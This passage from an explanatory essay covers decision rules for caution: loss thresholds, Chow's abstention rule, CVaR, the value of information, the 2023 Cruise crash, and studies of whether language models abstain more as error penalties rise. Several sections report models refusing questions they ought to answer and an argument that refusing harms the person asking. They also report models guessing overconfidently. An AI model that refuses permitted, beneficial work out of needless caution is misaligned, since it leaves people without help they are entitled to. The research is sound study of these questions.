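The benefit depends on the flaws being independent. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw in one argument also breaks the other, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the doubt adds one in ten million to the risk, a hundred times more than with independent flaws. The evidence on driverless cars is partly independent. Besides its mileage, Waymo reports a study that used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation doesn't require hundreds of millions of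 miles of driving, but it can be wrong about how people would react to the car. The IIHS researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, which guards against biased selection by Waymo. But they still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' crash reports, so an error in those data could affect both sets of results.

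## Caution as a decision rule

An estimate of the chance of error is useful only if the system acts on it. A cautious action reduces the loss if the system is wrong, but gives up some benefit if it is right. For example, a follow-up examination for a patient who is probably healthy takes time and causes discomfort, but it can catch a disease that would otherwise be missed.

A system can be cautious in three ways. It can abstain or hand the decision to someone else. It can choose an action that people can undo, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it, or one whose results vary less. It can also gather more information before it acts, such as by asking for a missing blood test. Each of these has drawbacks, so the system needs a rule for deciding when caution is worth them.

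### When to raise the alarm

Suppose the disease in the scan example is more dangerous than before, so that missing it has a loss of 20, while a needless follow-up still has a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is p, sending the patient home has a risk of 20p, and flagging the patient for a follow-up has a risk of 1 − p. Flagging is better when

20p > 1 − p
p > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

With the earlier loss of 10 for a missed disease, the threshold was 1/11, or 9.1%. In general, if a miss has a loss of M and a false alarm has a loss of F, the system should flag when

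p > F/(F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so a doctor can set it without putting a number on either loss. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is a 10% risk of such a cancer, so the doctor treats missing one as nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy.

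The losses can also differ from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. It should therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate.

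A threshold works only as well as the estimate that the system compares with it. Suppose a patient's true chance of disease is 8%, but the model reports 3%. The system calculates a risk of 0.6 for sending the patient home and 0.97 for a follow-up, so it sends the patient home. The true risks are 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 for going home and 0.92 for a follow-up, so the bad estimate adds 0.68 to the risk. When an estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold t, the added risk is

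(M + F) × |p − t|

where p is the true probability. A true 5% reported as 4% adds only 0.05, while a true 50% reported as 3% adds 9.5. A true 50% reported as 10% adds nothing, because the system flags the patient either way.

A model with good discrimination can still cause this kind of harm. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction from a cancer model by ten. The patients' ranking and the AUC would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and decline a biopsy he needed.

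Higher stakes also make the estimate harder to get right. If a miss caused a loss of 1,000,000, the threshold would be about one in a million, and the system would have to distinguish chances just above that level from chances just below it. By the rule of three, checking this would take millions of cases. If follow-ups involve little loss, the hospital can avoid the problem by flagging everyone, at a loss of at most 1 per patient. Without a safe, low-loss option like this, the threshold can still be calculated, but nobody can apply it reliably.

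### When to answer

The same reasoning gives a rule for abstaining, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and loses L points for a wrong answer. If its answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9, the system should answer only if its confidence is above 90%. At 80% confidence, answering would earn 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point on average, so it should abstain. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the threshold is 50%. If it loses nothing, the threshold is zero, which is why a test that does not penalize wrong answers rewards guessing.

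Researchers often write the rule in terms of penalties. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and c to abstaining, so the system should answer only if its confidence is above 1 − c. The two versions of the rule are the same when c = 1/(1 + L). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from case to case. A system could then require more confidence to answer a question about a drug dose than to name the director of a film.

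*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) correctly objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system has the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the system only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability is on. With L = 9, the threshold is 90%, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 92% or 99%. But if a system states 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, it answers when it should abstain and loses an average of 1 point per answer.

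### Caution without a dislike of risk

Both thresholds rise or fall with the stakes, but a decision-maker who uses them compares only averages, which economists call being risk-neutral. The bank refuses a $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud because it expects to lose more by approving the payment than by refusing it, not because it dislikes uncertainty. The argument about tolerable mistakes requires only this sensitivity to stakes. Language models can show something similar. Servajean and Servajean found that three models mostly became more reluctant to give an answer when the prompt described it as risky.

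A risk-averse decision-maker accepts a higher average loss to reduce variation or the chance of disaster. The models in the coding contracts experiment were risk-averse because they accepted a contract only when the odds were better than even.

One common way to build risk aversion into a system is to minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose a risky action has a 1% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise costs nothing, while a safe action always has a loss of 1.5. For the risky action, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 1% with a loss of 100 and another 4% with no loss, so

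CVaR = (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20

| | Expected loss | CVaR, worst 50% | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 1 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe action | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The risky action has the lower expected loss, but the safe action is better on all three CVaR figures. At α = 100%, CVaR equals expected loss. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss, and the strictest worst-case rules are based on that loss alone.

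The argument against using CVaR is that it counts disasters twice. A system that makes this choice 1,000 times will lose 1,500 by always playing safe and about 1,000 by always taking the risk, so the safe policy is worse if 100 already measures how bad the loss is.

A better reason for risk aversion is that the system may have underestimated the chance of disaster. Suppose the true chance is 3%, so the risky action has an expected loss of 3, but the system estimates 1%. A risk-neutral system would take the risk. A system that minimizes CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes would choose the safe action for any estimate above 0.075%, so it would still do so if its estimate were 30 times too low. But if the chance of disaster is 0.1% and the estimate is correct, the CVaR system accepts a certain loss of 1.5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

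### Finding out before acting

Gathering information is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the loss from gathering it. We can calculate this for the 1,000 look-alike patients in the earlier example, 200 of whom are ill. With a loss of 20 for a missed disease and 1 for a needless follow-up, the best policy without a blood test is to flag everyone. This leads to 800 needless follow-ups, which is a risk of 0.8 per patient.

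With the blood test, the hospital flags only the 250 patients with a positive result, which leads to 70 needless follow-ups. The other 750 have a 2.7% chance of disease, which is below the threshold of 4.8%, so the hospital sends them home and misses 20 cases. The total loss is 70 + 20 × 20 = 470, or 0.47 per patient. The value of the information is the difference between the two risks:

0.80 − 0.47 = 0.33

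The test is therefore worth doing if its own harm is below 0.33, or about a third of the harm of a needless follow-up. Vickers and colleagues describe how to estimate that harm by asking a doctor how many patients it would be acceptable to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 100, the harm of each test is a hundredth of the loss from a missed case, or 0.2, so the blood test is worth doing. If the answer is 50, the harm is 0.4 and the test isn't worth doing.

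Information has no value for a decision it cannot change. If a missed disease had a loss of 40, the threshold for flagging would be 2.4%. Even patients with a negative blood test would then need a follow-up, so the hospital might as well skip the test and flag everyone. Doubling the loss here removes the reason to collect more data, so Servajean and Servajean's advice to collect more when the risk is high has exceptions.

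Waiting for information is especially useful before an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that people could develop but not restore. A planner who waits may learn how valuable the area is and can still develop it later, while one who develops it now can no longer use that knowledge. Even a risk-neutral planner should therefore count the lost option against developing now. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

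An agent that manages a company's files can face the same problem. Suppose deleting an old folder saves 10 in storage costs, but there is a 10% chance that someone will need it, with a loss of 80 if it is gone. Deleting it now has an expected gain of 10 − 8 = 2, which looks better than the 0 from keeping it forever. Now suppose the agent can archive the folder for a month, after which it will know whether anyone needs it. Deleting it then saves 9 instead of 10, but the agent does so only if nobody needs it, which has a 90% chance, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

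This advantage depends on learning something during the month. If the agent learned nothing, the expected gain from waiting would be only 9 − 8 = 1, and deleting the folder at once would be better. Delay can also close off options irreversibly, for example if a tumour grows while a hospital waits for more tests.

### When refusing does harm

Chow's rule gives abstaining a score of zero, as if nothing happened to the person who asked. But someone who asks whether a pain needs urgent treatment still has the pain if the model declines to answer, and may wait too long to see a doctor. Let h be the harm of going without an answer. Answering is then better when

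p − L(1 − p) > −h
p > (L − h)/(1 + L)

With L = 9 and h = 2, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. At 80% confidence, answering still scores −1 on average, but refusing now scores −2, so the model should answer. If going without an answer is as harmful as getting a wrong one, h equals L and the threshold is zero.

Developers can easily leave h out because a wrong answer leaves a record that someone can complain about, while a person who gives up usually leaves none. Elkan advises measuring all outcomes from the same baseline. A company breaks this rule if it judges wrong answers by harm to the patient and refusals by harm to the company.

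Underconfidence makes over-caution worse. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely reported 90% confidence on the land-cover questions, so under a penalty of L = 9 it would have abstained on nearly all of them if it had followed its stated confidence. Abstaining would have forfeited points on the questions that required a calculation, where its accuracy was 94% and answering them all would have earned an average of 0.94 − 9 × 0.06 = 0.40 points each. But it would have avoided an average loss of 1.1 points each on the questions that required a map, where its accuracy was only 79%.

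Messoudi and Mansar measured a similar drawback in programs that have no human to ask and must block a prompt whenever they are unsure. One test required that at most 15% of the prompts the program allowed be harmful. When the program used the probabilities from the decision model Jev without adjustment, only 3% of the allowed prompts were harmful, but it blocked 31% of the harmless ones. A cut-off certified on held-out data kept the harmful share within the limit, at 13%, and blocked only 3% of the harmless prompts.

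The best reply to this objection is that a refusal can be partial. A model that is unsure what is causing a pain can still list the symptoms that need urgent treatment and say where to get help. This reduces h, the harm of going without an answer, and the model doesn't have to guess the cause. But h is still hard to estimate for a particular person, because it is much higher for someone who has no doctor nearby, and the model often cannot tell whether they do.

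### A cautious default that dragged a pedestrian

When something goes wrong, many systems take a default action that their designers believed was safe. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how such a default can fail. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes how a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The department found that this movement had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some, and it suspended Cruise's permit.

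Pulling over was meant to be the cautious choice. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the company designed the car's response to a collision to minimize safety risks and other disruption. The car would pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and stay where it was after others, depending partly on where the impact occurred.

An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, commissioned and published by Cruise (2024), found that the car wrongly classified the crash as a side impact because its laser sensors detected little of the woman just before it hit her. The car was meant to pull over after a side impact and make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error made it treat the spot as an unacceptable place to stop. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. Exponent concluded that an attentive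 human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The safety of the pull-over therefore depended on the car's estimate of where the woman was. Suppose needlessly staying in the lane has a loss of 1 and moving with someone under the car has a loss of 1,000. Pulling over is then right only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,001. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify has little basis for such a low estimate. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but the term means only a stable stop, not necessarily one that minimises risk.

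In Cruise's defence, pulling over may well be the best response to most collisions, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The failure was also rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Before the accident, the company's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. A flaw that rare has about a 5 to 39% chance of appearing in five million miles, so the clean record was weak evidence that pulling over by default was safe.

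A default that is right on average can still be improved by making it depend on which information the car is missing. Cruise changed the software and says the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October. Correcting a default also requires honest reporting. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) that the company would pay a $500,000 criminal fine because its report to the federal safety regulator did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

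### Handing over to a person

Cruise also employed remote staff who could help its cars. Koopman reports that they connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then the car was pulling over, having started to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Waiting roughly three more seconds would have given the staff time to connect, though they would have needed longer to understand what had happened. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified after a collision, even though Cruise was under public pressure because its cars had blocked traffic.

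A person who is available to help also needs the right information. The first recording the car sent to the remote staff was three seconds long and showed only the collision. A longer one, sent about three minutes after the crash, also left out the dragging. The live connection was more useful because rescuers at the scene used it to ask the staff to keep the car where it was.

The person also has to be better placed than the system to make the decision. Suppose a model is wrong in 30% of the cases it is unsure about, and each error has a loss of 20. A doctor who is wrong in 10% of all cases seems a much better judge, but the cases that the model finds hard may be hard for the doctor too. If the doctor is wrong in 25% of them, handing over reduces the risk by only

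(0.30 − 0.25) × 20 = 1

per case. This is worthwhile if the doctor's time and the patient's wait together cost less than 1. If the wait allows the disease to progress, at an average loss of 2, the model should decide for itself. A hospital therefore needs to measure how well its doctors do on the cases that the model hands over, because their overall accuracy can be misleading.

When a model refers more cases to a person, each review can become less useful. If a model refers 100 cases a day to a doctor who can review 20 properly, the doctor has to rush or leave most of them waiting. The hospital can refer only the cases where the model is least confident, up to the number the doctor has time for, but this works well only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

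Some systems can ask a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that can tell them what to do. Theorems about these systems assume that the mentor is available. In practice, a system also needs a safe way to wait for the answer. A file-managing agent can leave a folder untouched until someone replies, and a car that has stopped after a crash can usually stay still for a few seconds. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour can't wait like this, so its designers have to choose in advance what it will do if nobody responds.

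## Whether language models grow more cautious as errors cost more

Under Chow's rule, a system should demand more confidence before it answers as the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Researchers can test whether a language model does this by stating the penalty in its prompt and counting how often it abstains at each level. Their results range from a clear increase in abstention to no change, partly because they used different models and wording.

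### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random would score about 25 points instead of the 0 it would get by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's marking guide, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing made-up facts could score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

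These scores can also make a cautious model look less knowledgeable than it is. In a new run of the comparison between two OpenAI models, o4-mini got 21% of short factual questions right and GPT-5-mini got 16%. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 22% right and o4-mini 20%. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini had declined 63% of the questions. Most of these abstentions were justified, since only about 9% of the answers it added were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give.

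The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports how often models guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The same calculation on the OpenAI comparison gives 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini, though on different questions. Finding out whether a model would guess less if errors carried a larger penalty requires a test that varies the penalty, so one such rate is not enough.

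### Four frontier models under a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues ran such a test by adding the scoring rule to each question. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right was above t. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. They put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with t set to 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

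All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, stating the rule also improved their scores, shown here with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer:

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

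At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four models scored below a policy of always abstaining. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75 and gets 42 right. It earns 42 + 40 × 0.75 = 72 points, and always abstaining would earn 75. In general, the difference per question is

answer rate × (accuracy on answered questions − t)

so a model falls below always abstaining exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold. The four models were therefore right less than 75% of the time when they should have answered only above 75% confidence, and less than 90% of the time at the higher threshold.

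This is evidence that the models are overconfident, but not that they ignore the stakes. A model that applied each threshold perfectly to inflated estimates of its chance of being right would show the same pattern, much like the models in the coding contracts experiment.

The consistency check in the table is a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The check improved scores at every penalty when the prompt stated the rule. But on the ordinary test without a stated rule, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

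### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that language models became hardly more cautious as the penalty for errors rose. Their RiskEval test gave ten models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100. The probability of being right above which a model should answer therefore rose from 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard test written by experts), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and school mathematics problems.

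The models answered almost everything at every penalty. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, as it should, since a penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. The researchers then replaced the models' own decisions about whether to answer by applying the best threshold to their stated confidence. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 plus the penalty to make them comparable across penalties, and always abstaining scores 0.

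| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fitted stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

Overconfidence alone cannot explain these results. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 91%, but GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything even though its stated confidence averaged 67%. In the coding contracts experiment, by contrast, the models' decisions closely followed their estimates.

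Applying the threshold raised scores a great deal, but mostly by making the models abstain. GPT-5-nano made the most striking gain, from −0.69 to −0.004. Its average stated confidence was only 51%, so a threshold of at least 91% would have removed most of its answers. Even with the threshold, none of the ten models scored better on this exam than they would have by always abstaining. On GPQA, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each scored 0.007 with the threshold, just above the score for always abstaining, so their stated confidence was slightly useful there for choosing which questions to answer.

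Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this made almost no difference. Both versions of the prompt also asked the models for their best answer, which may have encouraged them to answer regardless of the penalty.

### Splitting the decision into steps

A model that answers too often may have misjudged its chance of being right, or it may have failed to weigh that chance against the payoffs. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations with a scoring rule that gave zero points for a right answer or a refusal and deducted one point for a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model with any doubt should refuse, however poor its estimate of that doubt. On GPQA, the models refused only 6 to 42% of the questions.

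The researchers then removed the questions and offered the models a gamble with the same payoffs, where they could pick one of four boxes or decline. The models declined 93 to 99% of the time. They could evaluate the payoffs on their own, but often failed to do so while also answering a question.

Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three prompts. The model answered the question, then estimated the chance that its answer was right, and used that estimate and the payoffs to decide whether to submit it. The table shows average scores for six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one. Always refusing scores 0.

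| Questions | One prompt with the payoffs | One prompt listing the steps | Three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | −3.47 | −3.43 | −1.31 |
| Medical licensing exams | −0.57 | −0.60 | −0.16 |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | −0.36 | −0.39 | 0.01 |

Listing the steps in one prompt had little effect, but giving each step its own prompt made the models calculate expected values far more often. Without this calculation, a model can also be too cautious. In one case, a model that was 95% confident reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, although answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

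Separate prompts also helped two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. On GPQA, o3-mini's score rose from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. Both scores stayed below zero because splitting the decision does not correct a model's overestimate of how likely it is to be right.

When the penalty for errors was small, splitting the decision slightly lowered the models' average GPQA score, from 0.40 to 0.36, where 1 means that every answer is right. With 8 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, even a blind guess among four options earns 1.25 points on average, so a model should never refuse. The models still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse in such cases, but then someone other than the model has to judge the stakes.

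### Why frequent abstention proves little

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a model that abstains often may be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than to the stakes. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues. Some prompts also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

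At a threshold of 0.75, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

A model is sensitive to stakes if its decisions change when the stakes change, so a test at a single level of stakes cannot detect this sensitivity. The same line raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule, so the models' caution at a threshold of 0.9 does not show that they were responding to the penalty for errors.

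Indiscriminate caution also sacrifices points when the penalty for errors is low. At a threshold of 0.5, the models with the extra line answered only 7% of the questions. Moon calculated that they would have answered 46%, and got 71% of those right, if the threshold had been applied to corrected estimates of their accuracy. That policy would have earned about 9 points more per 100 questions than always abstaining, while the models' own decisions earned 2.5 points more.

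Models that already abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 had little room to abstain more, so Moon also looked at four other models that abstained on 38 to 66% of questions with the line in place. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer it at 0.9, and Moon's data also make it possible to check this without knowing the model's confidence. Without the extra line, the models' decisions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the worst version. Some of these reversals might be consistent if the stated threshold changed a model's estimate of its own accuracy, but it would be odd for a higher threshold to make a model more confident.

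Small changes in wording affected abstention much more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that told the model it could say "I don't know", but gave no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

Even telling the models their chance of being right did not help much. Moon showed them their own answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and the answer, which resembles the better results Wu and colleagues got with bare gambles. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question included. But when they judged their own answers, the higher threshold raised their abstention by only about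 3 points.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that GPT-5-mini responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty. For a rational agent, the two are interchangeable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so that the agent should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty to 9 or the reward for abstaining to 0.88 would each raise that threshold to 94%. Moon found that the size of the reward made little difference either, and suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than how large the reward is.

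### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers first measured models' confidence on 1,000 four-option questions when they had to answer, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

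The researchers found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence cases. To test whether confidence affects abstention, they shifted the activations in each direction along it while the model was answering. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

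This is strong evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be purely the model's confidence in being right. The direction could partly represent an inclination to answer, because the researchers found it by comparing cases where the model gave its best answer much more probability than the abstain option with cases where the gap was small. The abstentions were also not very selective, since accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59% to 54% as the answer rate rose from 33.5% to 93%.

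In the last part of the study, the models were prompted to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was about as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question at that threshold.

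### Why the results differ

Confidence and stakes are separate inputs to a decision, and distinguishing them resolves part of the disagreement. A model that always requires 77% confidence before it answers uses its confidence but ignores the stakes. The experiment on Gemma's activations tested the effect of confidence, so its results are compatible with the flat responses to penalties that Wang and colleagues found.

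GPT-4o's response to stated thresholds is harder to reconcile with those flat responses, but differences between the prompts probably explain some of the discrepancy. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to estimate its chance of being right, compare that estimate with the threshold, and reply "5" (to ask a better-informed model for help) if the estimate was too low. This prompt did much of what Wu and colleagues achieved by splitting the task. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, so a model had to work out the threshold. Stating a penalty is probably not an obstacle in itself, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small check that used penalties instead of rewards for abstaining.

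The response to a threshold also depends on the model. Moon used the same rule as Kalai and colleagues, but the small open models did not respond to the threshold as the four frontier models had. Size does not fully explain the difference. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore respond to a threshold, but it may not do so with an ordinary prompt. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to do so.

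The two groups also measured success differently. Kumaran and colleagues looked at whether models abstain more as the threshold rises, while Kalai and colleagues also looked at whether the resulting decisions score better than always abstaining. The four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at high thresholds their decisions scored no better than always abstaining.

These results most plausibly mean that many models can adjust to the stakes when a prompt spells out the procedure, but do so unreliably and often start out overconfident. None of the experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so newer models may do better. The experiments also stated the stakes as numbers, whereas a model answering a patient who describes a symptom has to work out how harmful a wrong answer would be.

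### Putting the threshold outside the model

Developers can have the model answer every question and use separate software to withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, so that the model doesn't decide whether to answer. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers given. This does not guarantee a good score, which still depends on the confidence figures.

Moon built such a filter from the probability a model assigned to its own answer being true, and corrected that probability with isotonic regression on labelled questions. When the labelled questions came from the same mix as the test questions, the filter clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.75, the difference was too small to be sure of.

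The filter transferred poorly between data sets. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, it let through answers to 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. A filter fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious, but it still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. Distribution shift is again the problem, and fitting the filter on the harder questions seems safer.

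The correction also needs enough labelled questions. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, at a threshold of 0.75, a filter fitted on 100 labelled questions did worse than always abstaining, while one fitted on 200 did slightly better. Using all 2,540 labelled questions helped only a little more. Without the correction, the filter did far worse than always abstaining.

A carefully written prompt can sometimes work as well as an external confidence threshold for deciding which questions a model should answer. Zong and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked models for their confidence, stated the payoffs and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. They compared it with a threshold on stated confidence at the same answer rate. For Llama 3 8B, 52% of the answers were wrong with the prompt and 57% with the threshold. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 36% and 32%. The prompt is easier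 to set up, but the developer cannot be sure that changing the stated payoffs will change the answer rate by the right amount.

### Training models to abstain

Training could in principle teach a model to apply the threshold itself. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target response was an answer if the model's corrected chance of being right on that question was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

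The trained model did not learn a general rule. It answered 31% of test questions at the familiar threshold of 0.5, but only 17% at the new threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1% and did not clearly do better than always abstaining. Adding the irrelevant instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" undid the training, raising that answer rate to more than 90%.

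Training on four thresholds instead of two worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At 0.4 and 0.6, which were not used in training, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. But the sentence about short replies still made it answer 93% of questions. Moon ran this version only once, and with more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not be the only reason for the improvement.

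Results also vary between models. The two-threshold training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at a threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, where always abstaining scores 0. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a single model trained to adapt to different penalties responded only weakly, but models each trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when penalties were high. A model trained for one penalty could suit a service whose errors are always about equally serious. Using separate models would be less practical for a general assistant, which would need a way to judge the stakes of each question before choosing a model to answer it.

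## Planning for the worst plausible case

A system can use a loss threshold to decide whether a 5% chance of harm is acceptable, but it may have no good reason to put the chance at 5% rather than 1% or 20%. It may have seen few similar cases, or several models of the world may fit its data but give different estimates of the danger. Some decision rules handle this by keeping a set of probabilities and preparing for the worst of them.

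### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg popularised a puzzle about unknown probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A ticket pays $90 if a ball drawn at random has a colour named on the ticket.

| Colours on the ticket | Chance of winning | Expected value under the worst mix |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $30 |
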